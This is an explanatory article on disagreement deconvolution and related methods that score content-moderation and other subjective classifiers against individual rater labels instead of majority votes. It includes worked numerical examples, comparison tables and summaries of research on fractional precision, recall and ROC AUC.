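# Disagreement deconvolution: correcting classifier scores on subjective tasks for disagreement among raters

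## Majority labels and the scores computed from them

Disagreement deconvolution is a statistical method for correcting the test scores of machine-learning classifiers on questions people disagree about. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as comments into toxic or acceptable, or news articles into credible or not credible. Developers usually test a classifier by comparing its outputs with labels from people. When those people disagree, developers typically keep the most common label and drop the rest. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021) that the resulting scores greatly overstate how well people would receive the classifier's decisions. On one popular toxicity task, their correction lowered the reported performance from .95 to .73 ROC AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect. Their method is one of several that score a classifier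 against individual judgments instead of a single official answer.

### From a comment to a score

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) used a crowdsourcing platform to collect judgments on 115,737 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles. At least ten raters (also called annotators, labelers or judges) assessed whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. If seven of ten raters see an attack and three do not, the comment's majority label is "attack", and the three dissenting votes are not used again.

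The classifier gives the same comment a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, .425 in the Wikipedia work, and treats any comment that scores above it as an attack. A score of .6 on our comment counts as correct and a score of .3 as an error. These results would be the same whether all ten raters had seen an attack or only six. Smaller panels work the same way. In an example from *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), two raters call a text "offensive" and a third calls it "normal", so the final label is "offensive".

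Four metrics summarise the marks over a whole test set. For example, about 0.9% of randomly sampled Wikipedia comments were attacks by majority label, and the classifier's precision and recall were both .63 at the chosen threshold. In 10,000 such comments, about 90 are attacks. The classifier flags 57 of them and misses 33, and it also flags 33 comments that the majority considered harmless.

- Accuracy is the share of all items on which the classifier matches the label: 66 errors in 10,000 comments make 99.3%.
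- Precision is the share of flagged items that carry the positive label: 57 of the 90 flags are attacks, or 63%.
- Recall is the share of positive items that the classifier flags: it catches 57 of the 90 attacks, again 63%.
- ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen negative item receives a lower score than a randomly chosen positive one: at .95, the classifier puts 95 of every 100 such pairs in the right order.

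Accuracy is not very informative when positives are this rare, since a program that never flagged anything would reach 99.1%. Precision and recall make this failure obvious. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) stresses that ROC AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so it describes the scores themselves rather than the result of applying one threshold. All four metrics require deciding on the right answer for each item first, and developers ordinarily use the majority label.

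### What one label per item hides

A test set might have 100 items, each with two possible labels. Everyone agrees on 50 of the items, and people divide 60 to 40 on each of the others. The proportions in which people divide over an item's labels are its verdict split. A classifier that always outputs the majority label scores 100% against the majority labels. This figure is its majority-scored accuracy.

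Now pick an item at random, pick a person at random, and ask whether that person agrees with the classifier. On the unanimous items the answer is always yes. On the split items it is yes 60% of the time. The average over the test set is

(50 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.80.

This second figure is the classifier's individual agreement. A classifier can score perfectly on the test even if, on average, one person in five rejects its decision.

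The two figures can also rank classifiers differently, because the majority score counts every error equally. The table shows the perfect classifier and three imperfect ones.

| Classifier | Majority-scored accuracy | Individual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Matches every majority label | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong on 10 split items | 90% | 78% |
| Wrong on 10 unanimous items | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong on all 50 split items | 50% | 70% |

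The second and third classifiers get the same score on the standard test, though the third has made ten decisions that nobody accepts. The last one scores no better than a coin flip but satisfies as many people as a classifier with a score of 90%. So the majority score can make a classifier look better than people would find it, but also much worse if its errors fall on contested items.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) opens with such a case. A company tests a language model for comment moderation, finds that it matches the raters' majority vote only 80% of the time, and concludes that the model is not ready. Its data scientists object that the raters also disagreed with each other, and that missing a comment 90% of raters would flag seems worse than missing one 60% would flag.

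Hiring more raters per item does not solve the problem if their votes are only used to take a larger majority vote. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on an item and a classifier always sides with the 60%. The majority vote of three randomly chosen raters matches the more popular label about 65% of the time, so the classifier's expected score on such items is 65%. The expected score rises to 68% with five raters and, as Resnick and colleagues point out, approaches 100% as the panel grows. The proportion of people who agree with the classifier is 60% regardless of the panel's size.

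### Why majority labels became standard

The practice made good sense for ImageNet, its best-known success. ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs sorted by the objects in them, and a yearly competition built on it became the standard test of object recognition. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how its makers obtained the labels. They showed paid workers candidate images along with a definition of the category, and accepted an image only if a convincing majority confirmed that it matched. They asked several people about each image because workers make mistakes and do not always agree on the subtler categories. For example, a good consensus might require five votes for "Burmese cat" but far fewer for "cat".

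In this setting, a dissenting vote is mostly evidence about the voter or the difficulty of the picture. A picture of a cat still shows a cat even if one worker in five misses it. More importantly, the labels proved accurate when Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand. They found five errors, a precision of 99.7%.

Toxicity research took over the procedure on much less settled ground. Wulczyn and colleagues were uneasy about it at the time: they wrote that for personal attacks "one can argue that there is no single true class", and noted that most of their comments did not have a unanimous set of judgments. Agreement among their raters came to .45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They even trained some of their classifiers on the fraction of raters who saw an attack, and found that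 this improved the best model's ROC AUC from .959 to .966. But they computed that ROC AUC against the majority label. The discarded votes turned out to be useful even for predicting the majority. Wulczyn and colleagues did report a second figure, the rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the fraction of raters who saw an attack, and there the same model reached .68. (The two scales are not comparable, so the distance between .966 and .68 is not itself a measure of inflation.)

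The larger dataset that followed came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and contains nearly two million reader comments from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) reports that each comment received any label that at least half its raters chose. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a repackaged version of the data, uses the same cut-off and labels about 8% of the comments as toxic. A comment whose raters split evenly therefore gets the same label as one that every rater called toxic. Jigsaw's public competition on this data drew more than 3,000 submissions and used ROC AUC as its metric. In presenting the dataset, Borkan and colleagues called toxicity "inherently complex and subjective" and then assumed a test set with reliable labels, adding that the assumption is significant and does not hold in every use. They tried to reduce the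 problem by collecting many ratings per comment, which helps with careless raters but less clearly with real differences of view.

Gordon and colleagues suspect that the practice carried over so easily because of a misleading analogy between labelling comments and labelling photographs. Both tasks need many varied examples, and a person can decide each one quickly, but the analogy leaves out whether other people would decide the same way. They collect fairly stark evidence of disagreement about toxicity and misinformation. In one set of about 24,000 tweets, the crowdsourcing platform reported 92% agreement between raters, largely because of tweets that nobody found hateful. A majority of raters called 5% of the tweets hate speech, and all raters did so for only 1.3%. In CREDBANK, a dataset in which raters judged whether reported events had really happened, about 77% of events had more than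 70% agreement, but only 2% had complete agreement.

Majority voting remained common despite these findings. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) described it as the current standard for resolving disagreement among raters.

### Counting people instead of labels

The usual metrics measure the proportion of majority labels that a classifier agrees with. Gordon and colleagues proposed measuring the proportion of people it agrees with instead. The two proportions are nearly equal on photographs of cats, so nothing is lost by using the second measure everywhere. They differ on contested comments, as they did in the hundred items above.

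Several research groups train classifiers to predict how people would split, for example that 60% would find a comment toxic. The platform still has to remove the comment or leave it up, and Gordon and colleagues want to know what each person would think of that decision. Even if a classifier predicted every split perfectly, many users could still reject the platform's decisions.

A test set contains the votes of the people who labelled it, and those votes represent a wider public only to the extent that the raters resemble it. Counting individual votes does not correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about their 4,053 raters, and warned that these raters might read a comment differently from Wikipedia's own editors.

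### Differing opinions and inconsistent raters

A vote count also can't show why raters disagreed, which is why the 2021 method involves more than counting votes. Two raters may give different labels because they hold different opinions, but a rater may also misread the comment, click the wrong button, or see the matter differently on another day. A split of six votes to four can come from either kind of disagreement. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* therefore treats agreement between raters and the consistency of a single rater as separate properties.

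The two cases should be scored in opposite ways. If the four dissenters would stand by their answer, then any decision on the comment will displease a large minority, and the score should reflect that. If they had slipped, and would have joined the six on a second reading, then counting their votes against the classifier penalizes it for the raters' mistakes. In the hundred-item example, individual agreement would be 80% if every minority vote on the split items were a settled opinion, and 100% if every one were a slip.

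Much of the disagreement about offensive language seems to be opinion. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that modelling individual raters, using their demographic details and survey answers, improved the prediction of their ratings by 22% over a baseline that ignored who was rating. Random mistakes would not be predictable in this way. The paper also notes that members of the group a statement targets often disagree with the majority of raters, so the majority can outvote the people with the most relevant experience. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) objects more generally to efforts to minimise disagreement and "fix" datasets, since disagreement can come from the item and its context as well as from the rater.

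*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides more recent evidence from HateXplain, a dataset in which raters label a post and highlight the words behind their choice. It looked at posts on the border between "hateful" and "offensive". In 73.1% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, the two had highlighted substantially overlapping words. Highlights overlapped at least as much in pairs who disagreed as in pairs who agreed (the difference was not statistically significant). The raters who disagreed had apparently noticed the same thing but drawn the line between the two labels in different places. This is evidence against careless reading as the cause of their disagreement, but it does not establish that each rater would choose the same label if asked again a week later.

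Only asking the same person again can show directly how often raters contradict themselves, and datasets often discard these repeated answers. When a worker had labelled the same Wikipedia comment both as an attack and as not an attack, Wulczyn and colleagues deleted the labels. This is reasonable data cleaning, but it removes the evidence of inconsistency and leaves in the mistakes of workers who saw a comment only once.

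An evaluator who wants to correct a reported score must therefore first decide whether the majority or each rater should set the standard, because some tasks have one right answer and a dissenting vote on them is wrong. If each rater counts, the evaluator re-scores the classifier against individual labels, then estimates the raters' inconsistency and removes it. The result is hard to interpret without the best score that any classifier could attain, which is 80% in the hundred-item example. The number of raters per item is the last consideration, but anyone collecting a new dataset has to choose it before labeling begins.

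## Deciding whether the majority or each rater sets the standard

Resnick and colleagues use two properties of a task to decide whether the majority or each rater sets the standard. A task has objectivity if every item has a correct answer that does not depend on what raters think. It has equanimity if an error does the same harm whether the item is obvious or borderline.

### A tumour, a joke and a moderation policy

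Detecting a tumour on a scan has objectivity, because the tumour is either present or absent whatever the radiologists believe. For the patient, the task also has equanimity, because a missed cancer does the same damage whether 90% of radiologists would have caught it or only 60%. The radiologists' votes are a poor standard here because a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up will eventually show who was right. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against those results, even if the evaluator can get them for only a sample of the scans.

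Whether equanimity holds depends partly on whose losses the evaluator is counting. For a hospital assessing the same scans, missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught could bring more legal and reputational trouble than missing one that many would have overlooked. The harm then depends on how obvious the tumour was, so equanimity fails. Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against each radiologist's reading separately and averaging the scores, so that an error counts for more when more radiologists would have avoided it.

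A joke has no correct rating apart from what people find funny. Because the rating isn't objective, the evaluator should score the classifier against each rater and doesn't need to consider equanimity.

Either standard could suit a moderation policy. Suppose 90% of raters think one post breaks a rule against dehumanizing language, and 60% think another post does. If the rule has a right answer for every post and both posts break it, the second violation is harder to spot but is just as much a violation. If the rule is only general guidance, the first post is more dehumanizing than the second, and the splits among raters measure the difference.

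| Does a correct answer exist apart from the raters? | Is an error equally harmful on obvious and borderline items? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
| No | Does not affect the choice | Each rater's label, then average |
| Yes | No | Each rater's label, then average |
| Yes | Yes, and the evaluator can obtain the answers | The correct answers |
| Yes | Yes, but nobody can obtain the answers | No method has a theoretical justification |

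The majority vote is not the recommended standard in any row. Resnick and colleagues think the bottom row is rare, since objective facts usually become known eventually and obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. Some misinformation may belong there, though. Whether a reported event happened is a matter of objective fact, but it may be impossible to establish in time for the test.

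### Why one random rater gives an unbiased score

Asking a random rater to label an item is like drawing one ball from an urn whose balls are labels, in the proportions that people would give them. If 80% of people would flag a post, its urn has eight orange balls for flagging it and two blue balls for not flagging it.

On a subjective task, a decision benefits the people who agree with it. Resnick and colleagues follow the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham and define the decision's utility as its average benefit over the population. If the classifier flags our post, the utility is .8. Scoring against one rater's label gives either 1 or 0, but it gives 1 with probability .8, so the expected score is also .8. Averaged over all items, the expected score equals the classifier's individual agreement. The single-rater score is therefore an unbiased estimate, which may be too high or too low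 on a particular sample but is correct on average. With ten raters per item, the evaluator should score the classifier against each rater separately and average the ten results, which reduces the random error without changing the expected value. The argument also covers metrics such as precision and recall, which apply only to a whole set of items, if utility is defined as the expected score against a set of labels from one randomly chosen rater per item.

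The proof is very short because Resnick and colleagues define utility as the expected score against a random rater. Any serious objection is an objection to that definition, which gives everyone's judgment equal weight. Someone who thinks the targets of an insult should have more say than bystanders would want an average that gives the targets more weight. The result also assumes that each label reflects what the rater really thinks, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken clicks can bias even the single-rater score.

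A majority vote introduces a bias of its own. We have already seen it inflate a score on items that split 60 to 40, and it can also put two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose that 90% of people would flag 35 of every 100 posts, and 30% would flag each of the other 65. One classifier flags everything and another flags nothing. On average, flagging everything satisfies

.35 × .9 + .65 × .3 = 51% of people,

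and flagging nothing satisfies the other 49%. A panel of three random raters has a 97.2% chance of voting to flag a post from the first group, and a 21.6% chance for a post from the second. Scored against these panels, the classifier that flags everything gets 48.1% and the one that flags nothing gets 51.9%. With an unlimited number of raters the scores would be 35% and 65%. The vote pushes every split towards its nearer extreme, so the 30% of people who wanted the 65 milder posts removed gradually disappear from the score.

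The single-rater method also lets a manager set a fixed threshold with a clear meaning. Resnick and colleagues imagine a company that will moderate comments only if the best available process agrees with at least 80% of human labels. If no process reaches that level, the company might drop moderation, for instance by closing the comments section, as many newspapers did.

### Correct answers that nobody can look up

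For objective tasks without an answer key, Resnick and colleagues prove mostly negative results. Even a perfect classifier scores below 100% against any finite panel of fallible raters, because the panel's majority is sometimes wrong. In one of their simulated cases, half the items are positive, and raters mislabel 20% of the positives and 30% of the negatives. A classifier that is right 99% of the time scores 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority of five. Better agreement between raters raises the score, but even when they reach .82 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), the same classifier scores only 94% against one rater.

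Correcting a classifier's score for rater error requires knowing both the raters' error rate and how often the classifier and the raters go wrong on the same items. Suppose raters label 90 of 100 items correctly. A perfect classifier would match 90 of their labels. A classifier that made the raters' ten mistakes plus ten of its own would also match 90, though it would be right on only 80 items. Some correction methods assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the raters', which Resnick and colleagues consider generally unsafe.

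Larger panels do not reliably rank classifiers either. The next table scales one of their counterexamples to 100 items.

| | 20 clear positives | 40 clear negatives | 40 borderline positives | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater is right | 96% | 90% | 54% | |
| Items classifier A gets right | 18 | 24 | 32 | 74 |
| Items classifier B gets right | 12 | 32 | 20 | 64 |

A classifies ten more items correctly than B. When scored against one random rater, A matches the rater if both are right or both are wrong. On the clear negatives, this gives 24 × .90 + 16 × .10 = 23.2 expected matches. Across all three groups, A still leads, with 61.52 expected matches to B's 61.44.

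If each rater is right with probability p, the majority vote of three raters is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 99.5%, 97.2% and 56.0% for the three groups. Against this majority, A gets 63.14 expected matches and B gets 63.31. Both scores are closer to the truth than before, but B now wrongly ranks above A. This happens because the panel is much more reliable than a single rater on the clear negatives, where B is stronger, but barely more reliable on the borderline positives, which account for most of A's lead. By the same calculation, B is also ahead with five raters, and A is ahead again from seven.

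This reversal is less than a fifth of a point, too small for an ordinary test set to detect. Resnick and colleagues' other example, which uses a different metric, also works only when one classifier's accuracy on positive items is between about 95.9% and 96.1%. They also report that larger panels do improve the ranking by simple agreement when the items have only two distinct verdict splits. So these results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that majority votes usually rank classifiers wrongly. The near-tie in the table seems more worrying in practice, because A's true lead of ten points almost vanishes under both methods. The example also makes the favorable assumption that more than half of the raters are right about every item. If most raters share a misconception, the majority vote of a larger panel will reflect it more consistently.

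### When a written policy decides

Platforms that enforce written rules can object to scoring a classifier against each rater. If the policy forbids a post and a rater approves it, the rater has made a mistake, and the score should not penalize the classifier for disagreeing.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines set out one view and raters apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they say an engineer who has to apply a company's content policy may need prescriptive labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) uses the same distinction and recommends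 prescriptive guidelines for moderation systems.

The meaning of a dissenting vote depends on how the dataset's makers approached annotation. Under prescriptive annotation, it shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and combining several labels is a reasonable way to reduce the effect of these errors. Under descriptive annotation, a majority vote removes the differences the dataset was supposed to record.

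Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines affect agreement by having three groups of 20 raters label the same 200 Twitter posts. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines for deciding whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Average agreement was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among multiple raters, was .20, .78 and .15 respectively.

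This is good evidence for part of the objection. With detailed instructions, raters can largely set aside their own standards and apply someone else's, so a platform could avoid much of the disagreement about hate speech if it wanted to. But the control group agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions, so supplying a definition isn't enough to make a dataset prescriptive. According to Röttger and colleagues, most language datasets have neither encouraged nor discouraged raters' own views. An evaluator who uses one of these datasets can't assume that every dissenting vote misapplies the policy.

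Even raters who have experience with the rules sometimes disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators disagreed on 29% of the removed posts. Röttger and colleagues accept that every set of guidelines has gaps that raters must fill with personal judgment.

Resnick and colleagues instead reply that, even if the policy settles every case, a platform may care more about its obvious errors than its borderline ones. Equanimity then fails, and they still recommend scoring against each rater.

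This reply is weaker than their argument about jokes. They admit that other formulas could give obvious errors more weight, and call theirs a pragmatic choice because evaluators can measure it directly. Under individual agreement, if 90% of raters give the correct label, an error lowers the share who agree from 90% to 10%, a loss of 80 points. If only 60% give the correct label, the loss is 20 points. The obvious error thus counts four times as much as the borderline one, and a platform might reasonably prefer some other ratio.

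Both standards fail when most raters misread the policy. Suppose it forbids a coded insult that only 30% of them recognize. Scoring against each rater then rewards the classifier for leaving the insult up, and scoring against the majority rewards it even more. Only rulings from people who know the policy well can fix this, so a platform that wants to know whether its classifier follows the policy should get such rulings on at least a sample of posts. To find out how users would receive the same decisions, it needs descriptive labels from users, as Röttger and colleagues also recommend.

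### Do people mind obvious errors more?

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) provides some direct evidence on equanimity. The study used single sentences from people's descriptions of a laptop or jacket they wanted to buy. The true label was known because each writer had been asked to describe one product or the other. First, 54 crowd workers guessed the product. All of them got the easy sentences right ("it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too"), compared with about 70–80% for the difficult sentences and about 40–60% for the impossible ones.

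They then wrote the outputs of several imaginary classifiers by hand. Three classifiers each made eight errors on the same 30 sentences, for an accuracy of 73%. One made all its errors on easy sentences, another on difficult sentences and the third on impossible ones. Each participant judged the outputs of one classifier and afterwards estimated how many were correct.

| Where the eight errors fell | True accuracy | Accuracy participants perceived | Outputs participants agreed with |
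|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 73% | 66% | 64% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 78% | 86% |

The differences in perceived accuracy were statistically significant, with 45 participants in each group. Participants perceived even a flawless classifier as only 82% accurate on the mixed sentences, compared with 95% on a set of only easy ones. So people judged obvious errors more severely on a task that has correct answers, which is the combination Resnick and colleagues have in mind for moderation policies.

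However, the study measured what people noticed, and harm can occur without anyone noticing. A missed tumour harms the patient even if the scan was hard to read. The experiment supports weighting obvious errors more heavily if the platform's concern is its users' trust, but it provides little evidence about cases where the damage is physical or financial. The stakes were also very low, and Papenmeier and colleagues tested only one task.

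The last column of the table also raises a problem for using individual agreement to forecast how users will react. The crowd workers labelled the sentences without seeing any classifier's output. Their labels imply that participants would agree with the outputs roughly 48%, 62% and 75% of the time (taking the midpoint of each difficulty range). The actual figures are in the same order but 11 to 17 points higher. Some participants said they accepted the classification when they were unsure. Labels from people who have not seen the decision may therefore understate how many users would accept it, though whether accepting a decision out of doubt should count as agreement is a separate question.

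### Scoring a decision or a predicted split

A classifier can also predict the verdict split itself, and researchers disagree about whether to score that prediction directly. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, recommend doing so for ambiguous tasks. Their dataset contains about 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They want models to predict when a community's judgments will divide, and propose two alternatives to accuracy and similar metrics:

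- Total variation distance is the share of the predicted votes that would have to move to another label to reproduce the actual split. A perfect prediction scores 0.
- Cross-entropy takes the probability that the model gave to each label that raters actually chose, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are very costly.

Gordon and colleagues object that a platform still has to make one decision per item. If a model only produces probabilities, a person has to read them and decide. Gordon and colleagues accept that a model which predicts every split perfectly has done as well as it can in training, but they want to measure how much performance is lost when that prediction is turned into a single decision.

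The two approaches can rank models differently even on one comment. Suppose 60% of people find a comment toxic, and the platform removes any comment when the predicted share of people who find it toxic is above 50%.

| Predicted share who find it toxic | Decision | People who agree | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Remove | 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 95% | Remove | 60% | 0.35 | 1.23 |
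| 49% | Keep | 40% | 0.11 | 0.70 |

The model that predicts 95% makes a decision as popular as the perfect model's, while the model that predicts 49% makes the less popular decision even though its prediction is much closer to the true split. Lourie and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the quality of probability estimates and the quality of decisions. Two versions of the language model RoBERTa had the same cross-entropy on the anecdotes, 1.027, but scored .346 and .296 on macro F1, a metric that combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the labels.

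Cross-entropy also treats every rater's label as valid, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. If six raters call a comment toxic and four do not, the cross-entropy against the 60–40 split is the average of ten cross-entropies, one against each rater's label. Lourie and colleagues therefore already score against one rater at a time, in the sense that Resnick and colleagues recommend, but they differ from Gordon and colleagues over whether to score the model's probabilities or the action that follows from them.

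Total variation distance cannot be computed one rater at a time in this way. It requires the true split, and a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of that. With five raters per item, a model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split would still have an average distance of about 0.17 from the observed votes.

Individual agreement is the better measure once a platform has chosen its threshold and the classifier acts on its own. Distributional metrics are better for forecasting, as with the anecdotes, and for comparing models before choosing a threshold. They also suit systems that send contested items to human moderators, although a probability of .5 may mean either that people are evenly divided or that they all agree but the model can't predict their answer. A platform with such a system would need a distributional metric to check that the model identifies contested comments, and individual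 agreement to evaluate the comments it classifies without review.

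## Scoring a classifier against each rater's own label

An evaluator can compute individual agreement for any dataset that keeps its raters' separate labels. The simplest method, raw disaggregation, scores the classifier against every label without correcting for raters who contradict themselves.

1. Keep all the labels, including those on items where the raters tied.
2. Run the classifier on each item and apply the threshold that the platform will use.
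3. For each item, find the share of its labels that match the classifier's output.
4. Average these shares over all N items.

If item i has Kᵢ raters, the calculation is

individual agreement = (1/N) × Σᵢ (matching labels on item i / Kᵢ).

Suppose a classifier flags three comments, each labeled by five raters. All five raters flagged the first comment, three flagged the second and one flagged the third. The shares of raters who agree with the classifier are 1, .6 and .2, so individual agreement, their average, is 60%. Against the majority labels, the classifier is right on two of the three comments, or 67%.

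Vote counts are enough for this calculation, so the makers of a dataset can support it without publishing anything about who the raters were.

### Giving each item the right weight

Pooling all the labels and counting the matches gives the same answer if every item has the same number of raters. In the Jigsaw data, however, contested comments received extra raters, so pooling would give those comments extra weight.

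Take the hundred-item test from earlier, with 50 unanimous items, 50 items split 60 to 40, and a classifier that matches every majority label. Its individual agreement is 80%. Now suppose each unanimous item has five raters and each split item has ten. The pooled score is

(250 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.6) / 750 = 0.733.

The score has dropped by almost seven points, though neither the classifier nor anyone's opinion has changed. Weighting each label by 1/Kᵢ, as step 3 does, brings the score back to 80%.

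Averaging within items does not completely solve the problem if the first votes determine which items get more raters. Suppose three raters label an item on which people split 60 to 40, and the evaluator asks seven more only if the three disagree. The first three will all choose the popular label 21.6% of the time and all choose the other label 6.4% of the time, and the evaluator collects no more votes in either case. The popular label's expected share is therefore 63.4% instead of 60%. Using only the first three labels for every item removes this bias but increases random error.

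The mix of items matters even more. Half of the items in our test set are contested, but perhaps only a tenth of the platform's comments are. Individual agreement on the platform would then be .9 × 1.0 + .1 × .6 = 96%. Developers often add extra contested or toxic items to a test set because these are rare. To estimate agreement on the platform, an evaluator has to weight each type of item by how common it is there.

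### Precision, recall and ROC AUC with fractional labels

Like ordinary accuracy, individual agreement is not very informative when one label dominates. In an example from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a rater could reach 89% accuracy on one scale by giving every machine-written summary a 5. Precision and recall are more useful here, but computing them requires knowing which items are positive.

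One solution is to pick a random rater for each item, compute the metric against those labels, and repeat this many times. Fractional labels make the sampling unnecessary. An item's fractional label, p, is the share of its raters who chose the positive label, so a comment that six of ten raters call toxic counts as .6 of a toxic comment and .4 of an acceptable one. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, collect the formulas, which go back at least 20 years in research on search engines:

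- Precision is the sum of p over the flagged items, divided by the number of flagged items.
- Recall is the sum of p over the flagged items, divided by the sum of p over all items.
- ROC AUC compares pairs of items. A pair in which item j serves as the positive and item i as the negative has weight pⱼ(1 − pᵢ). The metric is the share of the total weight that belongs to pairs where j has the higher score.

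The table shows four comments with ten raters each. The classifier flags any comment that scores above .5.

| Comment | Classifier's score | Raters who call it toxic | Fractional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .9 | 10 | 1.0 |
| B | .7 | 6 | .6 |
| C | .4 | 4 | .4 |
| D | .2 | 1 | .1 |

The classifier is perfect on all three metrics against the majority labels. With fractional labels, precision is (1.0 + .6) / 2 = .80 and recall is 1.6 / 2.1 = .76. For ROC AUC, the pairs in the right order have a total weight of 3.16 and those in the wrong order .26, which gives 3.16 / 3.42 = .92. ROC AUC falls below 1 even though the classifier ranks the comments in the same order as the raters' votes, because some raters would call B acceptable and some would call C toxic.

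Comment B is partly positive and partly negative, so the formula can pair it with itself. Lionetti and colleagues write the metric in two ways. One counts such a pair as correctly ordered, which would give .93 on these four comments, and the other counts it as wrongly ordered, which would give .79. The calculation above leaves self-pairs out, as sampling one rater per item would. The choice matters in small test sets but hardly matters with thousands of items.

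Fractional precision equals the average precision from repeated sampling, but fractional recall only approximates the average recall. Suppose all raters call one flagged comment toxic and half of them call one unflagged comment toxic. Fractional recall is 1 / 1.5, or .67. Sampled recall is equally likely to be 1 or .5, so it averages .75. With a hundred comments of each kind, the two recall values differ by less than .001.

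Lionetti and colleagues tested whether fractional labels change which model scores best. They trained simple classifiers on features from four image-recognition networks, for nine tasks on photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays. The fractional scores were lower and closer together, and the best-scoring model changed on several tasks. The researchers also redrew the raters' labels 1,000 times on 13 tasks to see how stable the rankings were. The average rank correlation was .60 with fractional ROC AUC and .50 with the ordinary version. This improvement is modest, and small changes in score can reorder four similar networks. Some tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung, also have a correct answer, so the fractional score on them measures agreement with radiologists, which may differ from diagnostic accuracy.

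### When the majority score is too high or too low

On tasks with two labels, the gap between majority-scored accuracy and individual agreement depends on one number per item, the minority share m, which is the fraction of raters who chose the less popular label.

If the classifier matches the majority on an item, it gets 1 point on the majority score and 1 − m on individual agreement, so the majority score is higher by m. If it goes against the majority, it gets 0 and m, so the majority score is lower by m. Averaging over all N items gives

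majority-scored accuracy − individual agreement = (Σ m over items that match the majority − Σ m over items that do not) / N.

This is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of votes, including ties, where m is .5 whichever label the evaluator picks as the majority.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80 unanimous items and wrong on 20 items that split 55 to 45. Its accuracy against the majority label is 80%. It agrees with every rater on the unanimous items and with 45% of raters on the split ones, so its agreement with individual labels is 80 + 20 × .45 = 89%, 9 points higher. If it instead got the 20 split items right and 20 of the unanimous items wrong, it would still score 80% against the majority but would agree with only 71% of individual labels. Whether the majority score overstates agreement, and by how much, therefore depends on which items the classifier gets wrong.

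Understatement becomes less likely as the score rises. At 80%, there are four correct items for every error, so the score is too low only if the errors are on average more than four times as contested as the correct items. At 95%, they must be more than 19 times as contested. Since m can't exceed .5, a score of 95% can be at most 2.5 points too low but up to 47.5 points too high. Gordon and colleagues' best-known correction, for a toxicity classifier, was downward, which is unsurprising because the reported score was very high.

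In practice, classifiers do make more errors on contested items. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* trained the language model BERT on HateXplain and measured its accuracy against majority labels. It was right on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed on and 58% of the posts they disputed. If every disputed post split two to one, a correct answer would satisfy two thirds of the raters and an error at most one third. (It could be fewer, since HateXplain has more than two labels.) Individual agreement on the disputed posts would then be no more than

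.58 × 2/3 + .42 × 1/3 = 53%.

So the majority score is still at least five points too high on these posts, even though errors are about twice as common there. It would be too low only if BERT got more than half of them wrong.

*Underperformance or Pluralism* (Bulla, Mongiovì and Gangemi, 2025) argues that standard metrics may instead underestimate a model on subjective tasks. The main example is GPT-4's detection of moral values in Reddit posts. GPT-4 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of .55. Agreement among the human raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was .36. Because the scales are different, these figures don't show whether GPT-4 did poorly or about as well as people do.

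Their solution is to score people and the model in the same way. They set aside one rater at a time, use the average of the remaining raters' labels as a fractional standard, and compute that rater's precision, recall and F1. They then correct for chance and average over raters. For the model, they repeat the calculation with its outputs in place of the labels from the rater they set aside. On yes-or-no labels, their precision and recall are the same as the fractional versions above. GPT-4 scored .48 on this measure and the human raters scored .43. GPT-4 scored higher on all five pairs of values, narrowly on care (.61 to .58) and by much more on loyalty (.39 to .25).

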